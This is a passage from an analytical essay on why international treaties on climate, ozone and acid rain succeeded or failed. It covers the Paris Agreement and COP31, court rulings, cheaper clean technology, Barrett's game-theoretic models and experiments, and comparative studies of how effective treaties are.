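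The Paris Agreement's design attracted almost every country, but it also meant that leaving had few consequences. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined three months later, and left again in January 2026. President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement did not allow other parties to restrict trade in response.

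The latest UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without a general agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposed "Antalya pact" because it did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels. Observers disagree about whom to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that a small group of countries had blocked such wording. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung, who write for an advocacy group critical of rich countries, blame the EU for threatening to walk out. They say many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

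Both accounts point to the same procedural problem. The climate talks work by consensus because the parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so a few countries can block a decision. Members of the ozone treaty, by contrast, can tighten an existing limit by a two-thirds vote. The conference did settle 36 lesser items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries backed a goal of meeting 35 per cent of final energy demand with electricity by 2035.

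Since January 2026, EU importers have incurred a charge for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods, a trade measure intended to match what European producers pay. Barrett had argued in 2008 that such charges could stop production from moving abroad, but warned that identical products can be made with very different emissions. Developing countries object to the charge, and several raised it again at Antalya.

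### What courts have added

Some courts have turned general promises into duties. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It roughly met that target, partly because of the pandemic. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the rights of older women by doing too little about climate change. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice said, in an advisory opinion that is not itself binding, that all states must take care to prevent serious harm to the climate, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties, and that those that fail may owe compensation.

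Courts have been more cautious with companies. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions but overturned an order to cut them by 45 per cent.

American regulation shows how much legal duties depend on which government is in power. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act, the law used to limit leaded petrol. Two years later the EPA found that these gases endanger public health, which allowed it to regulate them. The agency repealed that finding in February 2026.

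### Cheap substitutes

When governments negotiated Kyoto, most alternatives cost far more than fossil fuels, but that is no longer true of electricity. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculates that power from a new large solar plant cost an average of 41.7 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. BloombergNEF, a research company, put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, more than 90 per cent below its 2010 level. About a quarter of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric, and in China about half were. The International Energy Agency found that two-thirds of the electric cars sold in China in 2024 cost less than comparable petrol cars even without subsidies, though in Germany electric cars still cost about 20 per cent more.

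Solar panel prices fell mainly because manufacturers learned by producing more. The price has dropped by roughly 20 per cent each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled. After ten doublings, a panel costs $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, of its original price. Governments paid for much of the early, expensive production. Japan subsidised rooftop solar in the 1990s, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power from 2000, and China then supported manufacturing on a huge scale. Companies had developed substitutes for CFCs because a treaty limited their use, whereas the push for solar power came mostly from national subsidies, some of which governments adopted partly to meet climate targets.

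Lower prices for clean technology weaken the free-riding problem. A country that gets $7 of benefit from an emissions cut would lose by making it alone at a cost of $10, but would gain at a cost of $6. Cleaner city air and smaller bills for imported oil add to the benefit. This helps explain why China, which had no emissions cap under the Kyoto Protocol, now buys more solar panels and electric cars than any other country.

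So far, the effect on global emissions has only been to slow their growth. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have repeatedly outpaced the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than expected. Emissions growth has fallen to an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. In 2025 emissions came to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect. That was slightly less than in 2024, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and emissions from fossil fuels still rose. Over the past decade 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

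Although solar power is a cheap substitute for new power stations, much of the new solar power has met growing demand rather than replaced coal. Owners of existing coal plants have already paid for them and will often keep running them as long as the electricity earns more than the fuel costs. Steel, cement, aviation and farming also lack alternatives as cheap as solar power. Because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, warming would continue even if emissions stopped rising. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the present rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

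Cheap substitutes for fossil fuels are cutting some of the emissions that the treaties failed to cut, and they seem to survive changes of government better than pledges do. Carbon Brief reported in 2025 that lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the recent reversals in American policy. But reaching zero emissions fast enough would still require governments to retire working equipment and pay for cuts that are not yet cheap.

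### Projected warming, then and now

Around the time of the Paris conference, most estimates put warming under existing policies at 3 to 4°C by 2100. Projections have since fallen, though unevenly. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives UNEP's figures for 2024 and 2025. For 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports the estimate under current policies, and Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action* reports the estimate under pledges.

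| Year of UNEP report | Warming by 2100 under current policies | If countries meet their pledges in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Small year-to-year changes in projected warming mean little. A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. The fall since 2015 is large enough to matter, but nobody can say with confidence how much of it is due to the agreement, cheaper technology or earlier forecasts that assumed too much coal.

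In October 2026 UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming by more than 0.1°C. In the lowest scenario it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require cutting emissions to 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035, and then removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century, which may not be feasible. If countries keep their current pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035.

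## How researchers explained the difference, 1990–2014

By 1992 governments had agreed to limit CFCs and, in much of Europe, sulphur dioxide, but the climate convention they had signed set no limits. Scientists had warned about all three problems. Political scientists and economists began to ask why the results differed. Some looked at how experts influenced governments, others at what each country stood to gain or lose, and others at whether a treaty could stop countries from free riding.

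### Networks of experts

Rival Mediterranean states agreed in the 1970s to control pollution. In his 1990 book *Saving the Mediterranean*, the political scientist Peter Haas gave much of the credit to what he called an epistemic community. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, define this as a transnational network of specialists who share views about what causes an environmental problem and which policies would control it. Ministers who do not understand a technical problem turn to these specialists for advice. Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and international agencies, where they can steer policy themselves. In Haas's account, Algeria at first opposed the Mediterranean plan and came to support it as its own marine scientists gained influence.

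In 1992 Haas applied the idea to CFCs. He described largely the same network of scientists and officials that Grundmann and Parson credit with the Montreal Protocol, so there is good evidence that it existed and pressed for deep cuts.

It is less clear that networks of experts explain why some warnings succeeded and others failed. Climate scientists built a larger network than ozone scientists, with a permanent panel to advise governments, but emissions kept rising. Specialists in antibiotic resistance had accepted that the problem was real by the early 1950s, yet no treaty followed. Haas's account partly allows for this, because experts must gain influence within government as well as agree with one another. But governments choose whom to appoint and whom to listen to, so experts may gain influence because a government already wants to act. James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, argued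 in the same 1992 journal issue that such a network is best seen as a coalition of believers. It still has to win over or outmanoeuvre those who would lose from its policy, and shared knowledge is not enough to do that.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, also object that explanations based on scientific understanding, public alarm or international institutions do not account for why countries reacted so differently to the same problem. British and American officials could read the same papers on ozone, but in 1987 they wanted very different treaties. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept, however, that a country acts on the danger it perceives, and that scientists shape this perception, as they did before West Germany changed its policy on acid rain.

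### Pushers, draggers and the countries in between

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta based their explanation on how much the pollution harmed each country and how much it would cost that country to cut emissions.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of cutting | Bystander | Pusher |
| High cost of cutting | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers should demand strict rules, draggers should resist them, and the other two groups should fall somewhere in between. A country can also change groups. Cheaper technology or payments from richer countries can turn an intermediate into a pusher, and new evidence of harm can turn a bystander into one.

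To test the scheme, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta had to measure both vulnerability and the cost of cutting emissions. For ozone, they used skin cancer rates as a sign of vulnerability, although skin cancer has other causes. For acid rain, they used European maps of critical loads and estimates of the cost of removing sulphur. The maps dated from 1991, six years after governments signed the Helsinki Protocol, so they were only a rough guide to what negotiators faced.

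Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that the predictions for ozone were largely right, but some of the most important countries were exceptions. The scheme classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. For acid rain, only the pushers behaved as expected. Countries in the other three groups mostly did little about sulphur in the 1980s and early 1990s.

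The scheme also treats each country as a single actor, which leaves out disagreements within governments. In the acid rain case, Britain's environment department was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol, but the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, overruled it. A researcher could not tell which of them would win from how vulnerable British lakes were or how much it cost to clean smoke.

Later tests on climate policy gave weaker results. In 1995 Ian Rowlands scored 24 countries on their exposure to rising seas and damage to farming, and on the cost of cutting emissions, then predicted whether each would promote an agreement, resist it or stay passive. Eleven did as predicted; random guessing among the three positions would get about eight right. *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement*, an undergraduate thesis by Schuster (2018), found that the full four-way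 scheme was exactly right about a third of the time, against a quarter for random guesses.

Yasuko Kawashima's 1997 interviews with experts in five industrial countries help explain the cases that the scheme predicted wrongly. As the scheme would suggest, American interviewees stressed the cost of cutting emissions, while those in the other four countries were concerned about the effects of climate change. But individual political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence on harm or cost, and Britain and Japan also responded to pressure from other governments.

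The scheme is therefore a reasonable first guess at which countries will lead, but it is a poor guide to what the others will do. It also doesn't address the main difficulty, which is that even if every country wants a strict treaty, each may prefer that the others make the cuts.

### Why only four countries cut

The economist Scott Barrett worked on that difficulty through the 1990s. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a simple model that extends the prisoner's dilemma from two countries to any number. Suppose there are 100 equal countries, and each either cuts its emissions or does not. Each cut gives every country a benefit of 1 and costs the country that makes it 3.5.

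A country that cuts spends 3.5 and gets back 1, so it loses 2.5 whatever the others do. If each decides alone, nobody cuts and everyone gets zero. If all 100 cut, each receives 100 and pays 3.5, for a net gain of 96.5.

Now suppose countries can sign a treaty. Its members decide together whether to cut, while each outsider decides alone and never cuts. If $k$ members cut, each member gets $k - 3.5$ and each outsider gets $k$.

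- With three members, each would get −0.5 by cutting, so they agree not to bother.
- With four members, each gets 0.5. If one leaves, the other three stop cutting, and the country that left gets zero. It therefore stays.
- With five members, each gets 1.5. If one leaves, the other four still gain by cutting, so the country that left gets 4. It therefore leaves.

The treaty settles at four members, who gain 0.5 each, while the 96 outsiders gain 4 each without cutting. The world gains 386 in total, or 4 per cent of the 9,650 it would gain if every country cut. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of a cut's cost to its benefit to one country.

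A threat to stop cutting if anyone left would not keep all 100 countries in the treaty. If one left, the other 99 would keep cutting, because each would get 95.5 by doing so and nothing by stopping. The country thinking of leaving knows this, and it would get 99 outside the treaty instead of 96.5 inside.

If the cost of a cut in the model rises from 3.5 to 99.5, a treaty of all 100 countries becomes stable, because the other 99 would stop cutting if one left. But each country then gains only 0.5 from the treaty. The model therefore implies that a treaty can hold all countries together without further help only when they have little to gain from it. Barrett had reached a similarly pessimistic result in 1994 with two other models.

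Barrett explains the Montreal Protocol, an apparent counterexample, by arguing that every industrial country, not only the United States, stood to gain from banning CFCs even if it acted alone. In his account, the treaty then only had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it. This explanation fits the European Community less well than the United States, since the Community was still asking for only a freeze in 1987.

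### What the result depends on

The number four depends on all countries being the same and on each cut having the same cost and benefit as the last. Real treaties involve a few very large emitters and many small ones. Later theorists found that with other plausible cost curves, a stable treaty can be almost any size. The model also leaves out payments between countries and assumes everyone can see who is cutting.

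Barrett's pessimism depends more on a less obvious assumption, that governments will not carry out a punishment that hurts them all. If countries face the problem year after year, they could all agree to cut emissions until one of them cheats, and then never cut again. In theory, this threat can keep any number of countries cooperating if they care enough about the future. Barrett rules it out because the countries could meet after the first breach and agree to start again, which would leave them all better off. His assumption is plausible for emissions cuts, but governments do sometimes accept losses to punish others, especially in trade disputes and wars.

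The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1995 that states generally obey treaties out of respect for international law, and that treaties seldom contain sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied the following year that compliance was high because most treaties required little. Barrett accepted the Chayeses' premise. Every member of the treaty in his model keeps its word, yet only four countries join. International law obliges states to obey only the treaties they choose to sign. If a treaty can deter members from leaving, it can also deter them from cheating, because cheating does no more harm than leaving.

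Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, reviewed the theory and the few studies that had measured what treaties achieved. These studies suggested that the cuts in the original Montreal Protocol, the two sulphur protocols and Kyoto were close to what the countries would have made out of self-interest. Finus also pointed out that such models assume governments try to maximise their citizens' welfare. Governments took decades to act on leaded petrol even though there was hardly any free riding to overcome, which shows how wrong this assumption can be. Barrett's theory addresses why willing governments fail to cooperate, and it does little to explain why a government ignores a harm at home.

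### A penalty for staying out

Trade measures can change what a country gains by staying out of a treaty. In the example of 100 countries, suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, lowering every outsider's payoff by 0.1 without affecting the members' payoffs. With $k$ members, an outsider gets $0.9k$ instead of $k$. If it joins, it gets $k + 1 - 3.5$, or $k - 2.5$.

| Countries already in the treaty | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
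|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 26 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| 50 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| 99 | 89.1 | 96.5 |

The penalty turns the dilemma into what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. Once 25 countries have joined, the next one loses nothing by joining, and every country after that gains. The treaty then grows to include all 100, and none wants to leave. But if only ten have joined, members do better by leaving, and the treaty shrinks back to four.

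A treaty can assure countries that others will join by not taking effect until a minimum number have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications, covering at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

The calculation rests on the optimistic assumption that imposing the penalty costs members nothing. Restricting trade also hurts the members' own importers and exporters, and outsiders may retaliate. If the penalty hurts members too much, outsiders will not believe that members will impose it. The cost was small for CFCs because they made up a tiny part of world trade. Restrictions strong enough to make a large country give up coal would be much more expensive for everyone.

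### Three requirements

In his 2008 article on climate treaties, Barrett argued that a treaty will solve the problem only if it attracts broad participation, gives its members a reason to comply, and requires deep cuts. He considered it easy to meet one or two of these requirements, but not all three.

In the example, if the treaty asks for no cuts, all 100 countries can join and comply fully, as happened with the 1992 climate convention. If it asks for cuts but gives up on broad participation, four countries will join and keep their word. If nobody checks compliance or punishes violations, all 100 can promise deep cuts and then not make them. Negotiators who improve one part of a treaty therefore often weaken another, as they did with the forest credits that kept Canada and Japan in Kyoto.

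Membership figures that Finus collected in 2004 fit this pattern. The 1979 convention on air pollution, which set no limits, had 48 parties, but only 22 had joined the Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30 per cent cut. The Montreal Protocol was the exception, with 181 parties compared with 182 for the framework convention that preceded it. Unlike Helsinki, it had trade measures, but the two protocols differed in so many other ways that the effect of those measures cannot be determined from this comparison.

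Barrett doubted that trade restrictions would be credible across all of climate policy. He proposed separate but linked agreements for different gases and industries, each with the enforcement that suited it best. Governments later did this for one group of gases, HFCs, when they used the ozone treaty to limit them.

### Games with a known danger point

If emissions beyond a certain level would trigger a catastrophe, fear of crossing that threshold might make countries limit their emissions, as a trade penalty might. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) shows that this can work in theory, provided everyone knows where the threshold is. An earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues was less encouraging. Groups of six students, each given €40, had to put a total of €120 into a common pot over ten rounds or face a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they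 had left. Only five of the ten groups succeeded. Barrett thought this was almost certainly because the players, unlike negotiators, were not allowed to communicate.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg let players make proposals and pledges before they paid. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group and could buy up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid all ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players also had €20 they could not spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money.

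If all ten players plan to buy 15 chips each, the group reaches exactly 150. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €0.05, plus €15 because the group falls short, so nobody has a reason to cheat. If nobody else buys any chips, one player cannot reach 150 alone and has no reason to try. The group only has to agree on which of these two outcomes to aim for, and it can do that by talking.

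In another version, the computer drew the danger point at random between 100 and 200 chips after the players had paid. Each chip above 100 lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the usual 5 cents added, a chip that cost €1 returned 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the ten players together. This brought back the dilemma, because the group did best by buying all 200 chips, but each player did better by leaving the expensive ones to the others.

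The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. With a known danger point, eight of ten groups avoided catastrophe, and in each of the two that failed, a single player had broken a pledge. When the danger point was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the danger point was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe, whether or not the size of the loss was also uncertain. Where only the danger point was uncertain, groups on average proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and bought 77.

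How much uncertainty does it take to ruin cooperation? In these games, a player gains €0.95 by holding back one expensive chip. If the danger point could lie anywhere in a range $R$ chips wide, doing so raises the chance of losing €15 by $1/R$. Holding back therefore does not pay as long as

$$\frac{15}{R} \ge 0.95, \quad \text{or} \quad R \le 15.8$$

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges, all centred on 150. The paper covers 500 students, but its results for the narrowest and widest ranges match the 2012 figures so closely that both sets probably come from the same games.

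| Danger point (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping catastrophe. In the third row, catastrophe struck every group. Uncertainty of about 7 per cent either side of the average was enough to make cooperation fail.

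### How far students resemble states

Barrett and Dannenberg say the chips represent what countries would have to do. They compare the game with one scientific estimate that the great ice sheets could become unstable at between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. That range is far too wide for fear alone to keep countries cooperating, and research is unlikely to narrow it enough in time. The same may be true of antibiotics, where resistant strains could take over once use passes some unknown level.

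The experiments are good evidence about incentives, because similar people behaved very differently when only the range changed, but they are weaker evidence about governments. The students were equal, anonymous and playing once for a few tens of euros, and they bore the loss themselves within the hour. Governments differ greatly in size, deal with each other for decades and can revise their promises as the evidence improves. They also answer to voters and companies, and most of the harm they are trying to prevent will fall on people who cannot yet vote. Some of these differences make cooperation easier and others make it harder, so cooperation on a treaty would not necessarily fail at the same point as it did in Magdeburg.

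The theory implied that players facing a very uncertain danger point would buy no chips, but more than a third bought exactly ten, all of them cheap. A later review, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that groups facing an uncertain danger point still did more than groups facing no danger point. Warning of a possible catastrophe may therefore lead to cheap emissions cuts but not expensive ones.

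Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that negotiators should rely less on fear of a tipping point and more on measures such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Publicity seems to be a poor substitute for such measures. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a later game in which players could name and shame those who gave too little, but this did little to prevent catastrophe. Barrett said this was because countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute".

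## Comparing many cases, 2001–2025: which features predicted action

Barrett's theory implies that governments will limit a hazard when they benefit from acting alone, or when staying out of a treaty leaves them worse off. Six groups of warnings are too few to test this, and people remember them partly because of how they turned out. Since 2001 several research teams have compared more cases, but their results differ, largely because they chose their cases differently.

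### Missed warnings

The European Environment Agency published 14 case histories in 2001 and 20 more in 2013. Specialists wrote the histories separately, and the editors then looked for recurring causes of delay. *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of the 2013 collection, lists the short time horizons of politicians and investors, the novelty of the technologies, the caution of scientists and the influence of companies with money at stake. It also observes that further research tended to reveal more harm. Doctors had linked asbestos to scarred lungs by 1929, but they did not identify it as a cause of lung cancer until 1955 or of mesothelioma until 1960.

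The causes on this list are plausible, but the collections cannot show which of them mattered, because nearly all the histories are about delay. Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 collection, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describes every case in the 2001 collection as a missed warning. Companies with money at stake may have opposed action in all of them. But DuPont also fought the first limits on CFCs, and the United States still adopted them within four years. Only a comparison that includes cases of prompt action can distinguish the causes of delay from features that are present in nearly every case.

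### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the 2001 collection, the editors invited industry representatives to submit cases in which governments had taken precautions that proved unnecessary. They received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner later searched more widely and gathered 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of works on exaggerated scares. They accepted only four, all American:

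- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided that farmers should plant more maize, because it expected a crop disease that did not return.
- In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. It reached 40 million people out of about 200 million, and the programme caused some deaths.
- In 1977 the government required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener it believed could cause cancer.
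- The Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken mandatory action against a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the activity did not pose it. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included cases in which critics had considered only one of several dangers, cases in which reducing one risk would have raised another, and alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

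Under a looser definition that also counted the unsettled cases as false alarms, the total would rise from four to more than thirty. That would be too many, since some of those risks may prove real, but four is probably too few, because scientists seldom become highly confident that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. Their definition also doesn't account for exaggeration. American acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some high-altitude spruce and fir forests, and it would still count if most of the warnings had greatly overstated the damage.

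The agency that published the study had long argued for earlier precautions, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions. They set out their criteria clearly, so readers can check the classification. But the count does not support their further claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. The agency selected its histories because the warnings had been missed, while the 88 cases came mostly from writers looking for overreactions, so neither group is a representative sample of all warnings. To estimate how often warnings prove false, a researcher would have to list the warnings scientists gave in a single year, such as 1975, and follow up each one, including those since forgotten.

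The agency's better argument is that a government can cancel an unnecessary rule but cannot restore an extinct species. However, cancelling a rule does not undo the harm it caused while in force. Slow approval of food irradiation, for instance, may have left more people exposed to food poisoning.

### Two databases of environmental agreements

In 2002 Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues published a comparison of 14 international regimes, meaning the rules and institutions that countries set up to deal with a shared problem. The regimes included those for the ozone layer and acid rain, and two non-environmental ones, on nuclear non-proliferation and satellite communications. The team divided the regimes into parts and periods to get enough cases for statistics, and ended up with 37 usable ones. Researchers scored each problem on a four-point scale from benign, where countries' interests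 largely agree, to malign, where they conflict. They also scored how well people understood the problem and how much the regime had changed behaviour.

The International Regimes Database, whose first results appeared in 2006, covers 23 regimes, divided into 92 parts. Two experts independently scored 80 of the parts and one expert scored the other 12, producing 172 sets of scores.

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, analysed both datasets the same way. The table gives their average correlations between conditions and results, controlling for one other condition at a time. A positive number means regimes did better where the condition was present, a negative number means they did worse, and a number near zero means the condition made little difference.

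| Condition | Miles: changed behaviour | Miles: solved the problem | Database: compliance | Database: improved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly understood problem | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Conflicting interests | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Power on the side of countries wanting action | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Regime added to knowledge of the problem | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

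Regimes did worse in both datasets when the problem was poorly understood. In the Miles data, conflicting interests did little harm by themselves but a lot of harm when the problem was also poorly understood. Underdal estimated the odds of a substantial change in behaviour at 19 to 1 (about 95 per cent) when capable institutions dealt with a benign problem that people understood fairly well, and at 1 to 8 (about 11 per cent) when weak institutions faced a malign and very uncertain one. These estimates come from only 37 cases, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between them is large.

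The results for power contradict each other, which suggests a problem with the scoring. The database experts thought that countries wanting action held more power in 70 per cent of cases, while the Miles team thought so in 42 per cent. The two projects covered different regimes, but their experts also disagreed about regimes that appear in both. Hindsight may also have affected the scores. An expert who knows that the ozone treaty worked may remember the problem as well understood, even though negotiators signed it before anyone had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

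Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objects to how Miles and colleagues, who deliberately included many kinds of problem, chose their cases. Because the regimes also differed, it is hard to tell whether a successful one had good rules or an easy problem. Mitchell suggests comparing agreements on very similar problems, such as tuna fishing in different oceans.

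The databases have a more basic limitation for studying what happens to warnings, because they include only cases that already had an agreement. They leave out warnings that never led to one, such as the warning about antibiotics in human medicine. The databases therefore help explain why some agreements work better than others, but not why governments make agreements about some hazards and not others.

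### Signing what they already meant to do

Countries that join a treaty may be the ones that had already decided to act, an objection George Downs and his colleagues raised in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, their 1996 reply to the Chayeses. Suppose 40 of 100 countries have already decided to cut their emissions. All 40 sign a treaty and make the cuts, while only six of the 60 non-members cut theirs. Members are then ten times as likely to cut emissions as non-members, even though the treaty changed nothing.

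Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the objection on a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can make not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that countries that made the promise were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein used the same data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, to look at when the change happened. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before signing. In those last four years, they behaved just like countries that had already signed.

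Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open trade, cannot be measured directly. Von Stein built a statistical model that accounted for them and found that the promise itself had little effect.

This is strong evidence about that promise but weaker evidence about environmental treaties. The IMF urged members to remove their restrictions before signing, so one would expect the change to come early. Most environmental treaties ask for cuts after signing. Governments may also change their behaviour because they expect a treaty, as some may have done before the Helsinki Protocol. In that case, the treaty has had an effect even though the change came first.

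Breitmeier and his co-authors doubt that undemanding treaties account for most compliance. In the International Regimes Database, states met or exceeded a regime's requirements in 80 instances, and experts judged that the regime had a large influence on behaviour in 52 of them. But that judgement depends on what the experts think states would have done without the regime, which is the point in dispute.

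In the same database, regimes with legally binding rules tended to contribute less to solving the problem than other regimes (correlation −0.27). Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that states may be less willing to accept binding rules when the rules are demanding, though they found only weak support for this.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of research on whether treaties achieve their aims. They found 224 quantitative studies and combined the results of 82. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm.

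Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that showed promise was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from the treaty's institutions. Procedures for complaints, oversight and openness made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better, perhaps because negotiators in larger groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. The team chose the comparisons by policy area and enforcement before seeing the results, and included them in its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

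The review gives reason to be less optimistic about treaties, but it does not prove that most of them fail. To combine studies of outcomes as different as child labour and air pollution, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. This shows how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was. If a study estimates an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1, its Z-statistic is 2. Four times as much data would typically halve the standard error, so the same effect would have a Z-statistic of 4. The average can also be near zero even if some treaties have strong effects.

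The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to obey. The two databases give the finding little support. In the Miles data, rewards or penalties aimed at individual countries correlated at only 0.13 with changes in behaviour and 0.02 with solving the problem. In the International Regimes Database, enforcement did about as well as helping countries comply.

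Hoffman's team also found that treaties appeared to have larger effects when measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may itself change how governments behave. But von Stein's results suggest that governments may instead sign when they are already changing course.

Böhmelt's *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, accepted for publication in 2025, looked at organisations instead of treaties. It covered six environmental bodies between 2008 and 2018, including the UN Environment Programme and the Multilateral Fund of the ozone treaty. Donor governments had scored each body in reviews of how well it met its aims and managed its money. Böhmelt compared these scores with levels of fine particles, a harmful form of air pollution, in the countries where the bodies worked.

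When the bodies working in a country improved, its air became slightly cleaner. Moving from the worst score to the best was associated with a fall in fine particles from about 26.3 to 25.5 micrograms per cubic metre, or 3 per cent. Countries may have let these bodies in because they already wanted cleaner air. Böhmelt used several methods to allow for this but acknowledges that none fully establishes what caused the improvement. Fine particles are also an odd measure for some of the six bodies, such as the Multilateral Fund, which pays to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

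### The historical cases side by side

None of these studies follows a set of warnings from the beginning, whether or not governments acted on them. The table below does this for some historical cases, but it is too small for a statistical test. "Yes" always means that the feature favours action. The ratings are judgements about conditions when the main limits took effect, or in 2026 where there are none, and other readers might rate several of them differently.

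| Case | Firm evidence | Cheap substitute | Few producers | Gain from acting alone | Easy to check | Means of enforcement | Little military value | Years from first warning to first binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 (West Germany) |
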